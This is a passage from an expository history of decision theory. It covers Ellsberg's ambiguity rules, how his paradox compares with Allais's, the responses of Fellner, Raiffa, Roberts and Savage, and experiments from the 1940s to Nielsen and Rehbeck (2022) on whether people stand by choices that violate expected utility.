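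$$\rho \cdot est_x + (1-\rho)\cdot min_x,$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the best estimate.

For the three-colour urn, Ellsberg gave $100 a utility of 6 and nothing a utility of 0. In the best estimate, the three colours are equally likely, but the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The bet on black has an estimated value of 2 and a worst case of 0, if the urn has no black balls. The bet on red or yellow has an estimated value of 4 and a worst case of 2, if the urn has no yellow balls.

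| Bet | Estimate | Worst case | Index if $\rho = 1/4$ | Index if $\rho = 3/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| on red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| on black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In general the four indices are 2, $2\rho$, $2+2\rho$ and 4, so the rule yields the usual choices for every $\rho$ below 1. At $\rho = 1$ it becomes expected utility, and the chooser is indifferent between the two bets in each pair. A larger sample from the urn raises $\rho$ and narrows the gap between the indices in each pair.

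The index can also be written as an ordinary weighted average of payoffs, but the weights then depend on the bet. With $\rho = 1/4$, black has a weight of 1/12 in the bet on black and 7/12 in the bet on red or yellow. An observer who read these weights as probabilities would conclude that the chooser thought black balls were rare when betting on black and common when betting on red or yellow. Ellsberg thought such people act as though the worst case were somewhat more likely than they believe, without actually expecting it.

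Ellsberg's rule allows a person to give up a better estimate for a safer one, whereas Chipman had suggested that ambiguity matters only between options with equal estimates. Ellsberg found that many people would still bet on red with one red ball removed from the urn. His rule implies that a person with $\rho = 1/4$ would keep betting on red until fewer than eight red balls remained.

Ellsberg expected a follower of Savage to object that a conservative chooser counts the worst possibilities twice, since her best estimate already gives them the weight they deserve. She would reply that she knows how little evidence her best estimate rests on. When the stakes are high, she wants an option that will do tolerably well across the whole range of reasonable probability distributions, without giving up too much if her estimate is right. She never picks a dominated option, and her preferences form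 a consistent ranking, so the objection rests only on the sure-thing principle, which she already rejects. Ellsberg admitted that her reasons were not uniquely compelling either, and that talks with the economist Thomas Schelling had made him question them.

The 1961 rule had an obvious gap, in that it could not account for the minority who prefer the ambiguous bets. In his thesis Ellsberg added the best case, $max_x$, and a measure of optimism, $\alpha$, so that the index became

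$$\rho \cdot est_x + (1-\rho)\,[\alpha \cdot max_x + (1-\alpha)\cdot min_x].$$

If $\alpha$ is below one half, the chooser makes the majority's choices on the three-colour urn, and if it is above one half, the chooser makes the minority's. Neither rule came with axioms on preferences like Savage's, and Moscati and Zappia think the lack of axioms is probably why the 1961 version did not catch on.

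### How the two paradoxes differ

The two paradoxes both conflict with Savage's theory, though they differ in almost every other way except their structure. Each uses two pairs of options, and the only thing that changes from one pair to the other is a part common to both options.

| | Allais | Ellsberg (three colours) |
|---|---|---|
| What the chooser knows | every probability | the probability of red, and of black and yellow only together |
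| Prizes | three | two |
| What fails to fit the usual choices | any utility function | any subjective probabilities |
| Shared part | an 89 per cent chance of the same prize | the payoff on yellow |
| What changing it does | removes a certain prize | gives known odds to one bet and takes them from the other |
| Condition violated | independence | sure-thing principle |

A defender of Allais's choices can accept every probability in the problem and agree that people should use them. She has to give up independence, and with it the rule of averaging utilities, unless she rejects the reduction of compound lotteries instead. A defender of Ellsberg's choices can keep independence and expected utility for all gambles with known odds, but she has to give up Savage's claim that a reasonable person's bets always reveal a single probability for each event. Someone could accept either set of choices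 and reject the other.

Allais specified only prizes and probabilities, so Hagen could remove the conflict between Allais's gambles and the sure-thing principle by rearranging the winning tickets. This reply does not work for Ellsberg's three-colour urn, because the colours are the states of the world and every bet specifies which colours pay. The urn problem also does not require reducing a two-stage lottery to a single stage, so it conflicts with the sure-thing principle directly.

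Ambiguity aversion, as later writers called the preference for known odds, can't explain Allais's choices, because his lotteries leave no odds unknown.

### Ellsberg reads Allais

Ellsberg did not mention Allais in 1961 and had not yet read his 1953 article. He almost certainly knew Allais's example, since Savage's book, which he had studied closely, discusses it at length. He most likely left it out because he thought it lay outside his subject. In his thesis, Ellsberg wrote that he would earlier have expected to accept Savage's postulates wherever there was a clear basis for definite probabilities, as with an urn of known contents, but added, "Now I am not so sure".

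Ellsberg had changed his mind between the publication of his own article and April 1962, when he submitted his thesis, after Allais sent him a long paper from 1955. Reading it led him back to Savage's corrected choice between Gambles 3 and 4, which rested on a single question, whether to trade a gift of $500,000 for a gamble. Ellsberg thought this question resembled the choice between Gambles 1 and 2, in which one option is certain. Savage never asked himself directly about a choice in which neither option is nearly certain, although Allais had built the example to test the difference between these two kinds of choice. Savage inferred his answer from the sure-thing principle, so his reflection could not have shown him that the principle was wrong.

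Ellsberg also doubted that Savage's corrected preference, for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4, was his real one. Gamble 3 has an expected value of $55,000 and Gamble 4 one of $250,000, with nearly the same chance of winning nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $2,500,000 a utility of 100, a person who prefers Gamble 3 must assign $500,000 a utility above 90. Ellsberg's colleague Andrew Marshall thought this was extraordinarily cautious, and Ellsberg agreed. In most moods Ellsberg would have chosen Gambles 2 and 4, which is consistent with expected utility, but he could see why a reasonable person might choose 1 and 4.

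He summed up the similarity between the two problems as "Certainty is to Risk, as Risk is to Ambiguity." In Allais's example, changing the shared payoff turns a risky option into a sure thing. In the three-colour urn, it turns an ambiguous bet into one with definite odds. In both cases, the change adds or removes a feature of the whole option that comparing payoffs state by state misses.

But his own decision rules do not apply that idea to certainty. When the chooser knows the odds, the range of reasonable distributions shrinks to one. The best estimate, the worst case and the best case are then equal, and the index equals expected utility whatever the values of $\rho$ and $\alpha$. A person who follows either rule and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Ellsberg also assumes that the chooser obeys Savage's axioms when the odds are known, because an observer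 uses those choices to measure the utilities in the index. Someone who makes Allais's choices has no such utilities, so nobody could compute the index for her.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote the introduction to the printed edition of Ellsberg's thesis, observes that Ellsberg acknowledged the difficulty, made some suggestions about it and left it unsettled. In May 1962 Ellsberg sent a draft of the thesis to Savage, calling it "a 400-page letter to you, designed to change your mind". After a short reply to a critic in 1963, he left decision theory for military analysis.

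## How were Ellsberg's choices explained before and after the term ambiguity aversion?

Economists now usually attribute Ellsberg's choices to "ambiguity aversion", a term that came into use long after 1961 and that Ellsberg disliked. The earliest critics offered other explanations. In the same issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* as Ellsberg's paper, the Yale economist William Fellner wrote that people give less weight to probabilities they do not trust. In that issue Howard Raiffa also argued that the choices are mistakes and that a coin toss can show people why. Two years later the statistician Harry Roberts argued that people had misunderstood the bets.

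### Fellner's slanted probabilities

Fellner tried a version of the two-urn problem with decks of cards. His subjects could bet on a colour of their choice, using either a deck whose composition he guaranteed or one they knew nothing about. Most chose the deck with the guaranteed composition.

*Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) describes how Fellner explained Ellsberg's choices. In his account, the weight a person gives an event when she bets may differ from how likely she thinks it is. If her opinion is what Fellner called a "shaky" judgement, she distorts it, and she distorts it more the shakier it is. He expected this above all with unique events, and he did not think it irrational. He called the distorted weights slanted probabilities. Suppose a subject thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown deck but gives each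 a weight of only 0.4 when money is at stake. Both weights are below the 0.5 that the guaranteed deck offers, so she prefers that deck whichever colour she backs. Her two weights add up to 0.8 rather than 1, so they can't be probabilities.

The idea came from a wider complaint about utility theory. In *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, an undated one-page statement, Fellner defined uncertainty as the part of a risky situation that a person's probability judgements leave unresolved. Theorists had classed people's reactions to uncertainty as a love or hatred of gambling, then ignored them to keep the theory simple. Fellner thought simplicity did not justify this, and he wanted to measure these reactions separately from utility.

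Ellsberg was sure that he and Fellner were studying the same behaviour, and he admired Fellner's plan to measure a person's utilities in clear situations before turning to unclear ones. But as he understood Fellner's theory, each event had one weight, and the correction for shaky probabilities did not depend on which bet the person was considering. He doubted that this could explain everything people did.

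Slanting the weight of each colour does not explain the usual choices in the three-colour urn. If red keeps its true weight of 1/3, and black and yellow are each slanted down from 1/3 to 1/4, the bet on red beats the bet on black, which matches what most people choose. But red or yellow then has a total weight of 7/12 and black or yellow only 1/2, while most people prefer to bet on black or yellow. Any weights that favour red over black will have this problem, because the weight of yellow is added to both sides. Fellner could reply that "black or yellow" should have its own unslanted weight of 2/3, since everyone knows that 60 of the 90 balls are one or the other. The weight of a combination would then no longer follow from the weights of its parts, and he would need a further rule for how much to slant each combination.

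In his thesis Ellsberg preferred to represent shaky opinions by intervals of probability, borrowing from Cedric Smith, a statistician at University College London. Smith imagined someone willing to stake 2 to win 1 on sun against rain, and 1 to win 4 on rain against sun. The first bet implies that he thinks sun at least twice as probable as rain, and the second that he thinks it at most four times as probable. At odds of 3 to 1 he may decline to bet either way. De Finetti had ruled this out by assuming that a person will take either side of a bet at a single price, but Ellsberg saw no reason to assume it. Smith had shown that someone with such a gap between his prices need not accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens, and Ellsberg used this result to defend people who kept their choices in the urn problems.

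### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa was himself tempted by Ellsberg's choices, and so were his students. He wrote that people often stopped thinking carefully when a problem contained "cloudy or fuzzy" uncertainties. Once he suggested another way of looking at the bets, his students chose in line with the axioms. He concluded that people need to learn how to deal with uncertainty, and saw no reason to change the theory.

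His other way of looking at the three-colour urn brings in a fair coin, which decides which bet you hold.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | bet on red | bet on black or yellow |
| Option B | bet on black | bet on red or yellow |

Someone with the usual preferences would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Raiffa let a coin toss decide which bet she holds. Under option A, she bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails. Under option B, she bets on black if it lands heads and on red or yellow if it lands tails. She prefers A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer A to B. Raiffa then compared the same two options by the colour of the ball, and for every colour both give an even chance of winning.

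| | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | wins on heads | wins on tails | wins on tails |
| Option B | wins on tails | wins on heads | wins on tails |

Both options give an even chance of $100 whatever colour comes up. Raiffa argued that because the options are equivalent, the preferences that favoured A must contain a mistake.

A coin also works on the two urns. Toss it to decide whether to back red or black in the unknown urn. If that urn holds 20 red balls and 80 black, your chance of winning is

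$$\tfrac12 \times 0.2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.8 = \tfrac12,$$

and it is one half for any other mixture as well. Nobody who may pick the colour should then pay extra for the known urn. Ellsberg had seen this coming. He noted in 1961 that he never let people choose both the colour and the urn, and never told them beforehand which bets he would offer, and he granted that a coin might affect their choices if he did. Fellner's subjects did choose their own colour, so the argument applies more directly to his decks than to Ellsberg's urns.

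Ellsberg replied to Raiffa at length in his thesis, in the same chapter as his discussion of Allais. He argued that Raiffa had either changed the problem, so that the answer no longer applied to the original bets, or relied on a preference that was not compelling. According to Zappia, one of Ellsberg's complaints was that Raiffa's version of the problem suppressed significant information.

What the coin changes becomes clear if one applies Ellsberg's own rule to the two options. As before, let $100 have a utility of 6 and nothing a utility of 0, and let $\lambda$ be the unknown probability of black. The bet on black is worth $6\lambda$, and the bet on red or yellow is worth $6(1-\lambda)$. Option B is therefore worth

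$$\tfrac12 \cdot 6\lambda + \tfrac12 \cdot 6(1-\lambda) = 3$$

for every possible $\lambda$. Option A is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 3$. A shortage of black balls hurts one of the bets in B exactly as much as it helps the other, so the toss cancels the ambiguity. Someone who follows the rule is indifferent between A and B, as Raiffa says she should be, and still prefers red to black when there is no coin. She rejects only the step from liking A's bet better on each side of the coin to liking A better as a whole. That step is the independence axiom again, applied this time to mixtures of ambiguous bets instead of mixtures of lotteries with known odds.

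Raiffa's side can reply by considering what happens after the coin lands. If she holds B, she now has a single ambiguous bet, and she would pay a little to swap it for the bet that A would have given her. She would do so whether the coin landed heads or tails, although she thought A and B equally good before the toss. To avoid this, she has to keep taking into account the side of the coin that did not come up, as Machina later recommended for Allais's choices. Some people who care about ambiguity will dislike this consequence enough to change their minds, even though they have made no arithmetic error.

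### Roberts and the misunderstood bets

Roberts taught in the Chicago statistics department that Savage had helped to create. In 1963 he argued that people violate the axioms because they make mistakes or misread the problem, and that they would stop once someone corrected them. He denied that vague opinions explained much of this behavior.

In some versions of the two-urn problem, a subject may suspect that whoever filled the unknown urn will stack it against any colour she picks, and so avoid that urn for both colours even if she does not care about ambiguity. Ellsberg had written that a subject can always ask how the experimenter might have rigged the urn and what he is after. But Ellsberg's questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, so he had little reason to cheat.

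In his rejoinder, *Vagueness and Decision*, Ellsberg (1963) argued that Roberts's own remarks pointed to the importance of vagueness. He also said that Roberts was describing the wrong people. Many subjects no doubt misread the bets, or regret their choices once they see the conflict with the axioms, but Ellsberg was interested in people who violated the axioms deliberately and did neither. Several of them were decision theorists, including Marschak and Dalkey, who are unlikely to have misunderstood four bets on a coloured ball. Roberts's explanation might still hold for most other people, but nobody could tell from Ellsberg's conversations how large a share it covered.

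### What Savage wrote in private

Savage published no reply to Ellsberg. Zappia has studied Savage's letters, now at Yale, and finds him less sure of himself in them than in print.

In February 1962 Savage promised to send Ellsberg written comments in time for Ellsberg's thesis, but there is no sign that he ever sent them. The next month de Finetti asked Savage whether he had read Ellsberg's article, in which Ellsberg claimed that Savage had answered one of the questions inconsistently. Savage did not deny this. He replied that he and Ellsberg had talked at length in Ann Arbor, that Ellsberg was intelligent but blind to certain aspects of the subject, and that there "may be a grain of truth in what he is trying to say". He added that he was finding it very difficult to clear his own head.

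He was less enthusiastic in a letter to Fellner that May. After long conversations with Ellsberg, he felt that the new ideas did not improve on his own book for the normative purpose that interested him. Fellner answered within days. In recent experiments, Fellner had found that many very intelligent people remained averse to uncertain odds even after hearing both sides of the argument, and he thought it arbitrary to rule that they were not entitled to this aversion.

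Savage replied to Fellner thirteen months later. He asked which of his assumptions Fellner thought arbitrary, and admitted that they did not satisfy him either. In practice he made more realistic assumptions, but he did not know how to "make a mathematical theory" out of them. When Fellner named the sure-thing principle, Savage wrote back on 1 July 1963 that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along". Neither Fellner nor Ellsberg had axioms to replace the principle.

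De Finetti told Ellsberg in August 1962 that he agreed with Raiffa in essentials. He said that expected utility was "not a moral law" and that people might have good reasons for not following it, but that he would not call any other criterion rational unless someone disproved the theory mathematically.

Savage had meanwhile been pressing de Finetti about Smith's intervals, for a paper they were writing together in Italian. He objected that their draft made it sound as if enough effort could always turn a vague opinion into a precise one. In his own experience it could not, since he could put only a very uncertain probability on total war in the near future. The printed paper compares a person in doubt to a group whose members each hold a definite opinion but disagree. Savage still distrusted intervals. In 1962 he wrote that upper and lower probabilities "at least double the vagueness that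 they intended to alleviate", because each limit is as hard to fix as a single number. Yet in 1964 he told de Finetti he now thought they had exaggerated somewhat in repeatedly claiming that anyone who does not act on a prior distribution, meaning one definite set of probabilities held before the evidence comes in, suffers unnecessary loss.

Zappia concludes that Savage held back because his critics had no axioms, not because he thought their point irrelevant, and contrasts this with Savage's firm public rejection of Allais. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because Savage also accepted that anyone who kept Allais's preferences after thorough deliberation would have to modify the sure-thing principle. He had another motive for silence in the 1960s, when he was trying to persuade hostile statisticians to start every analysis from a prior distribution. Admitting that some priors are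 vague would not have helped his cause. The surviving correspondence is also incomplete. The clearest difference is that Savage publicly called his first response to Allais an error, but never says this of his responses to Ellsberg in the surviving letters.

### From ambiguity to ambiguity aversion

Most decision theorists sided with Raiffa, and the discussion soon died down. Zappia points out that nobody yet had axioms to replace Savage's, so abandoning them would have left the theory without foundations.

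Ellsberg borrowed the word "ambiguity" from psychology, where Else Frenkel-Brunswik had written in 1949 about intolerance of ambiguity as a personality trait. He used it to describe the state of a person's information. Besides urns, his examples were the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had discussed the same idea under the name "credibility", Fellner wrote of "uncertainty", and Ellsberg himself often preferred "vagueness".

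Adding "aversion" to "ambiguity" shifts the explanation from people's information to their tastes. It suggests that people dislike ambiguity as a risk-averse person dislikes risk, but the two dislikes are separate. If you think red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, a bet on red has an even chance with either urn, so neither bet is riskier by your own estimate. Someone who enjoys risk may still insist on the urn whose contents are known.

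It is hard to establish who coined the term "ambiguity aversion." Ellsberg did not use it in his 1961 article. By the early 1990s, economists and psychologists who surveyed the experiments were describing people as averse to ambiguity. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (1995), Fox and Tversky credited Ellsberg with observing the phenomenon but attributed it to the comparison between a vague bet and a clearer one.

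In a 2011 note for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, Ellsberg declined credit for ambiguity aversion and wrote that he had never regarded it as what he was investigating. He said he had repeatedly pointed out at the time that some of his subjects deliberately and consistently chose the more ambiguous bet, and he thought them no less reasonable than the others. The original article supports his account. In it, he mentions a person who asks what is the best she might reasonably expect from each bet, and remarks that this question could lead to the choices this minority made.

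Ellsberg made the later term "ambiguity aversion" easy to apply, because his 1961 formula covers only the cautious majority. He chose their pattern because it was the most common and because it matched most of the existing advice on ambiguous decisions. He called such people conservative, and noted that his rule would often favour a familiar policy, even a risky one, over an innovation with unclear consequences. He added that some readers would count this in the rule's favour and others against it, and that some might want to reverse the rule. He thought there was more than one sensible way to act on poor information, though caution was the most common.

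### How Allais and Ellsberg came to share a chapter

Ambiguity aversion does not describe the choices in Allais's problems, where all the odds are known. A preference for guaranteed prizes cannot explain Ellsberg's choices, since every bet on the three-colour urn can lose.

Nobody in the 1961 symposium connected the two problems. According to Zappia, the participants were arguing about probabilities, whereas Allais had attacked the utility axioms using lotteries with given probabilities. The connection came through Savage's table of numbered tickets for Allais's lotteries. Ellsberg also laid out his urn bets in columns, and Raiffa rearranged them in a similar table, which made the two examples look alike. Ellsberg explored the resemblance in his thesis, which was not published until 2001. By then experimenters had been giving both problems to the same subjects for decades, and textbooks such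 as *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), by Andreu Mas-Colell and colleagues, covered both as violations of expected utility.

The Allais and Ellsberg examples do not show the same dislike of uncertainty, though students who meet them side by side can easily think they do. If someone opened Ellsberg's urn and counted 30 balls of each colour, the bets on red and on black would have equal chances, as would the two bets on pairs of colours, and the reason for the usual choices would be gone. New information about the odds can't do the same for Allais's lotteries, because the chooser already knows all the odds.

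## When were the examples tested, and did people stand by their choices?

Allais sent out a questionnaire and Ellsberg questioned people at seminars, but neither ran a controlled experiment. Psychologists had been running experiments on gambling since the 1940s, mostly to measure how much people value a sum of money or a chance of winning. Researchers began testing the theorists' own examples on groups of subjects only in the 1960s. Several of them also studied whether people who break an axiom still want to after hearing the case for the axiom, the question that had divided Savage and Allais.

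### Measuring utility with dice

In 1948 the American psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta published an experiment in which people bid for chances of winning a prize. The bidders overvalued small probabilities and undervalued large ones. Moscati places the result among several of the time which suggested that bettors have "psychological probabilities" that differ from the mathematical ones. The experiment did not test independence, because Preston and Baratta looked at the price of one gamble at a time, and a person may overpay for a long shot just because large prizes have a very high utility for them.

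The Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller and his doctoral student Philip Nogee tried to measure utility. From February to May 1949, they had ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen gamble with real money, giving each a dollar at the start of every session. The experimenters showed a hand of poker dice, told the subject his odds of beating it with a roll of five dice, and named a prize. He could refuse the bet, or accept it and win the prize if he beat the hand or lose five cents if he didn't. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

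People do not always give the same answer to the same question, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone had pointed out in the 1920s. Mosteller and Nogee therefore offered each bet many times and counted a subject as indifferent at the prize he accepted half the time. They set the utility of refusing at 0 and the utility of losing five cents at −1. If $p$ is the chance of beating the hand and $M$ the prize at which the subject is indifferent, then

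$$p\,u(M) - (1-p) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad u(M) = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A hand that he can beat one time in six thus identifies the sum of money whose utility is 5. Seven hands gave seven points on his utility curve. The method worked for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be cautious and the guardsmen to like risk.

Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict whether each subject would accept more complicated bets involving two hands at once. They wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped" but went in the right general direction. The results gave Friedman and Savage "mild optimism" about expected utility. Critics, including Allais and the young Ellsberg, thought the results were inconclusive or hard to extend to realistic situations.

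Drawing the utility curves could not count against the theory, because each indifference only fixes one unknown utility. The predictions could count against it, but a wrong prediction might come from a badly measured curve, misunderstood odds or a wavering subject as easily as from a violated axiom. Subjects could also always refuse the bet, so every choice included a sure option. Allais's example needs both a choice that includes a sure prize and one that does not, and Mosteller and Nogee never offered the second kind.

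Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, found a different weakness. His experiments, published in 1953 and 1954, confirmed that bettors' subjective probabilities differ from the stated ones, which he pointed out undermined the utility curves. Suppose a subject treats a one-in-six chance as one in four. The prize at which he is indifferent then has a utility of 3, but the formula, which uses the stated chance, gives 5. The experimenter has one equation and two unknowns, the utility and the subjective probability.

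The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel designed their own experiment around this problem and ran it at Stanford in the spring of 1954 with nineteen male students. The students bet on rolls of a die that had one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three. The researchers checked that each student did not care which syllable won, which showed that he treated the two as equally likely. They too concluded that utility was measurable and that their results supported the theory.

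### Why nobody tested the pairs for a decade

Allais's pairs of lotteries can test expected utility without measuring anyone's utility, because no utility function fits choosing both A and D. Edwards also opposed expected utility, but in his 1954 review of research on decision making, which psychologists read widely, he dismissed Allais's questionnaire as unusable.

Mongin attributes the dismissal to the field's habits. Psychologists studied whole decision rules without breaking them down into axioms. Their statistical methods were suited to measuring magnitudes, so they tended to estimate a utility curve first even when they wanted to check an abstract hypothesis. The questionnaire was also easy to criticize because its questions were hypothetical, whereas Mosteller had paid his subjects in cash. Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis had already insisted in 1942 that a satisfactory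 experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli".

The theorists who did understand the purpose of the examples had little interest in collecting data. Savage and Raiffa analyzed Allais's lotteries to defend the axiom. Few economists knew how to run an experiment, and Moscati adds that the results of Mosteller and Nogee, and of the Stanford group, made the psychology of gambling seem less urgent. Experimenters therefore worked on utility curves and left the paradoxes to the theorists.

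### Putting a price on ambiguity

One of the first direct tests used Ellsberg's problem. Becker and Brownson (1964), in *What Price Ambiguity?*, offered subjects urns of red and black balls. The possible number of red balls had a wider range in some urns than in others, and some subjects would pay to draw from the urn with the narrower range. Someone who obeys Savage's axioms and thinks red is equally likely in both urns should not pay to choose between them.

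A price is stronger evidence than a remark at a seminar, because the person gives something up. But, as with Ellsberg's two urns, it is evidence against Savage's axioms only if the person would pay whichever colour wins. A price also doesn't show whether people would regret their choice after seeing that it conflicted with the axioms, which was what Ellsberg cared about.

### MacCrimmon's executives

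Kenneth MacCrimmon's doctoral research at the University of California, Los Angeles, focused on whether people stood by their choices. In a summary published in 1968, he said he wanted to explore the normative implications of the postulates of decision theory. His 38 subjects were business executives, and he phrased the problems as simple financial decisions. He tested five postulates, including independence, for which he used a variant of Allais's problem.

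Each executive first chose one gamble from each of two pairs. MacCrimmon then handed over two written answers that he said came from earlier participants. One contained choices that fit expected utility and a defense that paraphrased independence. The other contained the choices Allais expected and a defense of the sure prize. The executive had to say in writing which answer was better and why. MacCrimmon repeated the exercise twice with small changes, then interviewed the executives individually in person to check that they had understood the problems and to discuss the competing reasons.

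During the interviews the executives moved towards independence, which seemed to vindicate Savage. But an experimenter who checks that a subject has understood an axiom has to explain it again, and the subject may take the explanation as an expert's argument for the axiom. MacCrimmon's figures don't show how many executives moved because they saw a mistake and how many because they thought the experimenter favoured the axiom. He also did not report how many ended up with choices that matched the reasons they had endorsed.

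The form of the problem may also have led more subjects to agree with the axiom. Like Savage with his numbered tickets, MacCrimmon described the gambles by the events in which they paid, not by probabilities alone. Mongin objects that this replaces independence with a different condition. The description by events also lets subjects easily see where two gambles pay the same, which defenders of the axiom want people to notice.

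### Two experiments by Slovic and Tversky

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky took the objection to the interviews seriously. In a 1974 paper, they dropped the interviews and returned to Allais's own lotteries, stated as probabilities. Their 29 subjects chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. Subjects who had violated independence read an argument in the style of Savage, and the rest read one in the style of Allais, so that both groups were pressed to change their minds.

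In the final round, 17 of the 29 subjects still made Allais's choices after exposure to Savage's reasoning. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, observe that few people revised at all. Subjects are therefore unlikely to be simply doing whatever the experimenter's text recommends. The lack of revision is weaker evidence that they were convinced of their choices, because someone who answers the same question twice within a short time may repeat the first answer out of inertia.

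Slovic and Tversky then gave the same problems and arguments to 39 other people, who read both arguments and rated each on a numerical scale before making any choice. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly followed expected utility. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile this with their earlier result and drew no overall conclusion.

One explanation is the order of events. In the earlier experiment, people had already chosen when they were given the argument, and the easiest course was to keep their choice. In the later one, they had no earlier choice to defend, and they had just read Savage's way of setting out the gambles. They may have used it as a method even if they found it less persuasive as an argument.

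Differences in taste for risk can also explain the gap between marks and choices. Expected utility permits two patterns, A with C and B with D. A person who is willing to take risks may agree that security is a good reason for a cautious person to take A, and still choose B and D because she wants the larger prize. Her choices fit the independence axiom, but that doesn't mean she accepts it. An experimenter therefore learns less from choices that comply with the axiom than from choices that violate it, because many people comply by taste without ever having considered the axiom.

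In another 1974 paper, Herbert Moskowitz had subjects choose, read reasons for the choices and discuss them with each other, and then choose again. He also presented the same problems in several visual forms to see whether the layout mattered. By the last round people had moved towards expected utility, though a significant share still made the paradoxical choices. Discussion thus had some of the effect of MacCrimmon's interviews, even though no expert took part. People may have been persuaded by a good argument or by the most confident members of their group.

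### How often, and in which direction

Mongin puts the rate of violation in most of these studies between 27 and 42 per cent for pairs of Allais's type. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky found 61 per cent in 1979 with carefully chosen numbers, and Slovic and Tversky found 59 per cent (17 out of 29). The samples were small, and the rate evidently depends a good deal on who is choosing and how the problem is worded.

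On its own, a violation rate of 27 to 42 per cent would be weak evidence against the theory. Two of the four possible patterns violate independence, so people who tossed a coin for every answer would violate it half the time. The direction of the violations is stronger evidence. Coin-tossers would choose A with D as often as B with C, but Mongin notes that most violators choose A and D. Careless slips cannot easily produce that imbalance, but it could still come from the kind of error Savage admitted to, in which a person is drawn to one side for reasons they would reject on reflection.

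### General rules in place of arguments

MacCrimmon returned to the subject with Stig Larsson in 1979. They tested only 19 people but asked each one far more questions, systematically varying the prizes and probabilities for both the common consequence effect and the common ratio effect. Violations of expected utility depended on the relative size of the prizes, not their absolute size, and still occurred when neither lottery in a pair offered a certain prize. The common ratio effect produced clearly more violations than the common consequence effect.

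MacCrimmon and Larsson also replaced the arguments with a long list of general rules and asked subjects to rate their agreement with each from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10. Some rules restated independence, while others were rules of thumb that contradict it, such as preferring certainty in some circumstances. On average, subjects rated the certainty rule higher than the rules drawn from expected utility. But the average ratings were all above 5, so subjects seem to have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

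Comparing each person's marks with the same person's choices is more revealing. In the common ratio problems, 12 of the 19 chose clearly against the expected utility rules, and this group gave notably higher marks to the certainty rule. The three who always followed expected utility marked its rules very slightly higher. This suggests that people were acting on principles they held. The results for the common consequence problems, which include Allais's own, did not fit this pattern. There, 10 of the 19 followed expected utility throughout, yet on average they gave its rules lower marks than the certainty rule, which they had not followed.

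MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that "many careful, intelligent decision makers" appear to violate some of the axioms "even upon reflection". A few such people would be enough to support Allais's modest thesis that a rational person may choose A and D. But Mongin points out that MacCrimmon and Larsson published only group averages, so readers cannot tell how many individuals both broke the axiom and endorsed a rule that justified breaking it.

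Research of this kind then almost stopped. Tversky gave up trying to build rationality into experiments and turned to describing behaviour, and most of the field followed him.

### Letting people choose their axioms

Four decades later, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck returned to Savage's idea that a preference can be a mistake by the chooser's own standards. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, and used real money throughout. Most earlier experimenters had explained an axiom in connection with a particular problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck, like MacCrimmon and Larsson, asked people about the axioms in general, but they did so before showing participants any problem in which they might break one.

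The experimenters presented each axiom as a rule that could make choices for the subject, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. If a subject chose lottery $p$ over lottery $q$, the independence rule would select the mixture containing $p$ over the matching mixture containing $q$. A subject who adopted a rule might learn at payment time that it had determined her choice, but otherwise she would choose for herself. To detect subjects who would agree to any rule, a problem MacCrimmon and Larsson had faced, the experimenters also offered the reverse of each rule. For independence, the reverse would select the mixture containing $q$ when the subject chose $p$ over $q$.

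In the experiment, 83 per cent of subjects adopted independence as a rule and 14 per cent adopted its reverse. The subjects then chose between lotteries, including three sets of questions likely to produce violations of independence. Of those who had adopted independence, 75 per cent broke it at least once. Across all six axioms tested, people who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

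Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each subject the rule she had adopted beside the choices that broke it. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both or leave both unchanged. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people that tested only independence. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each way.

| Rule adopted and then broken | Violations | Left as they were | Rule dropped | Choices changed to fit the rule | Other |
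|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Their reverses | 124 | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Its reverse | 29 | 38 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Its reverse, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck read the top row as evidence that people often regard their violations as mistakes, but do not claim that every violation is one. Subjects who revised anything usually changed the choice and kept the axiom. With the reverse rules, they more often gave up the rule.

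The rows for independence support Savage much less. In the laboratory, people left nearly half of their violations unchanged. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence 31 per cent of the time, and changed them to fit its absurd reverse just as often. If these changes showed insight into the axiom, people should have made fewer of them to fit the reverse.

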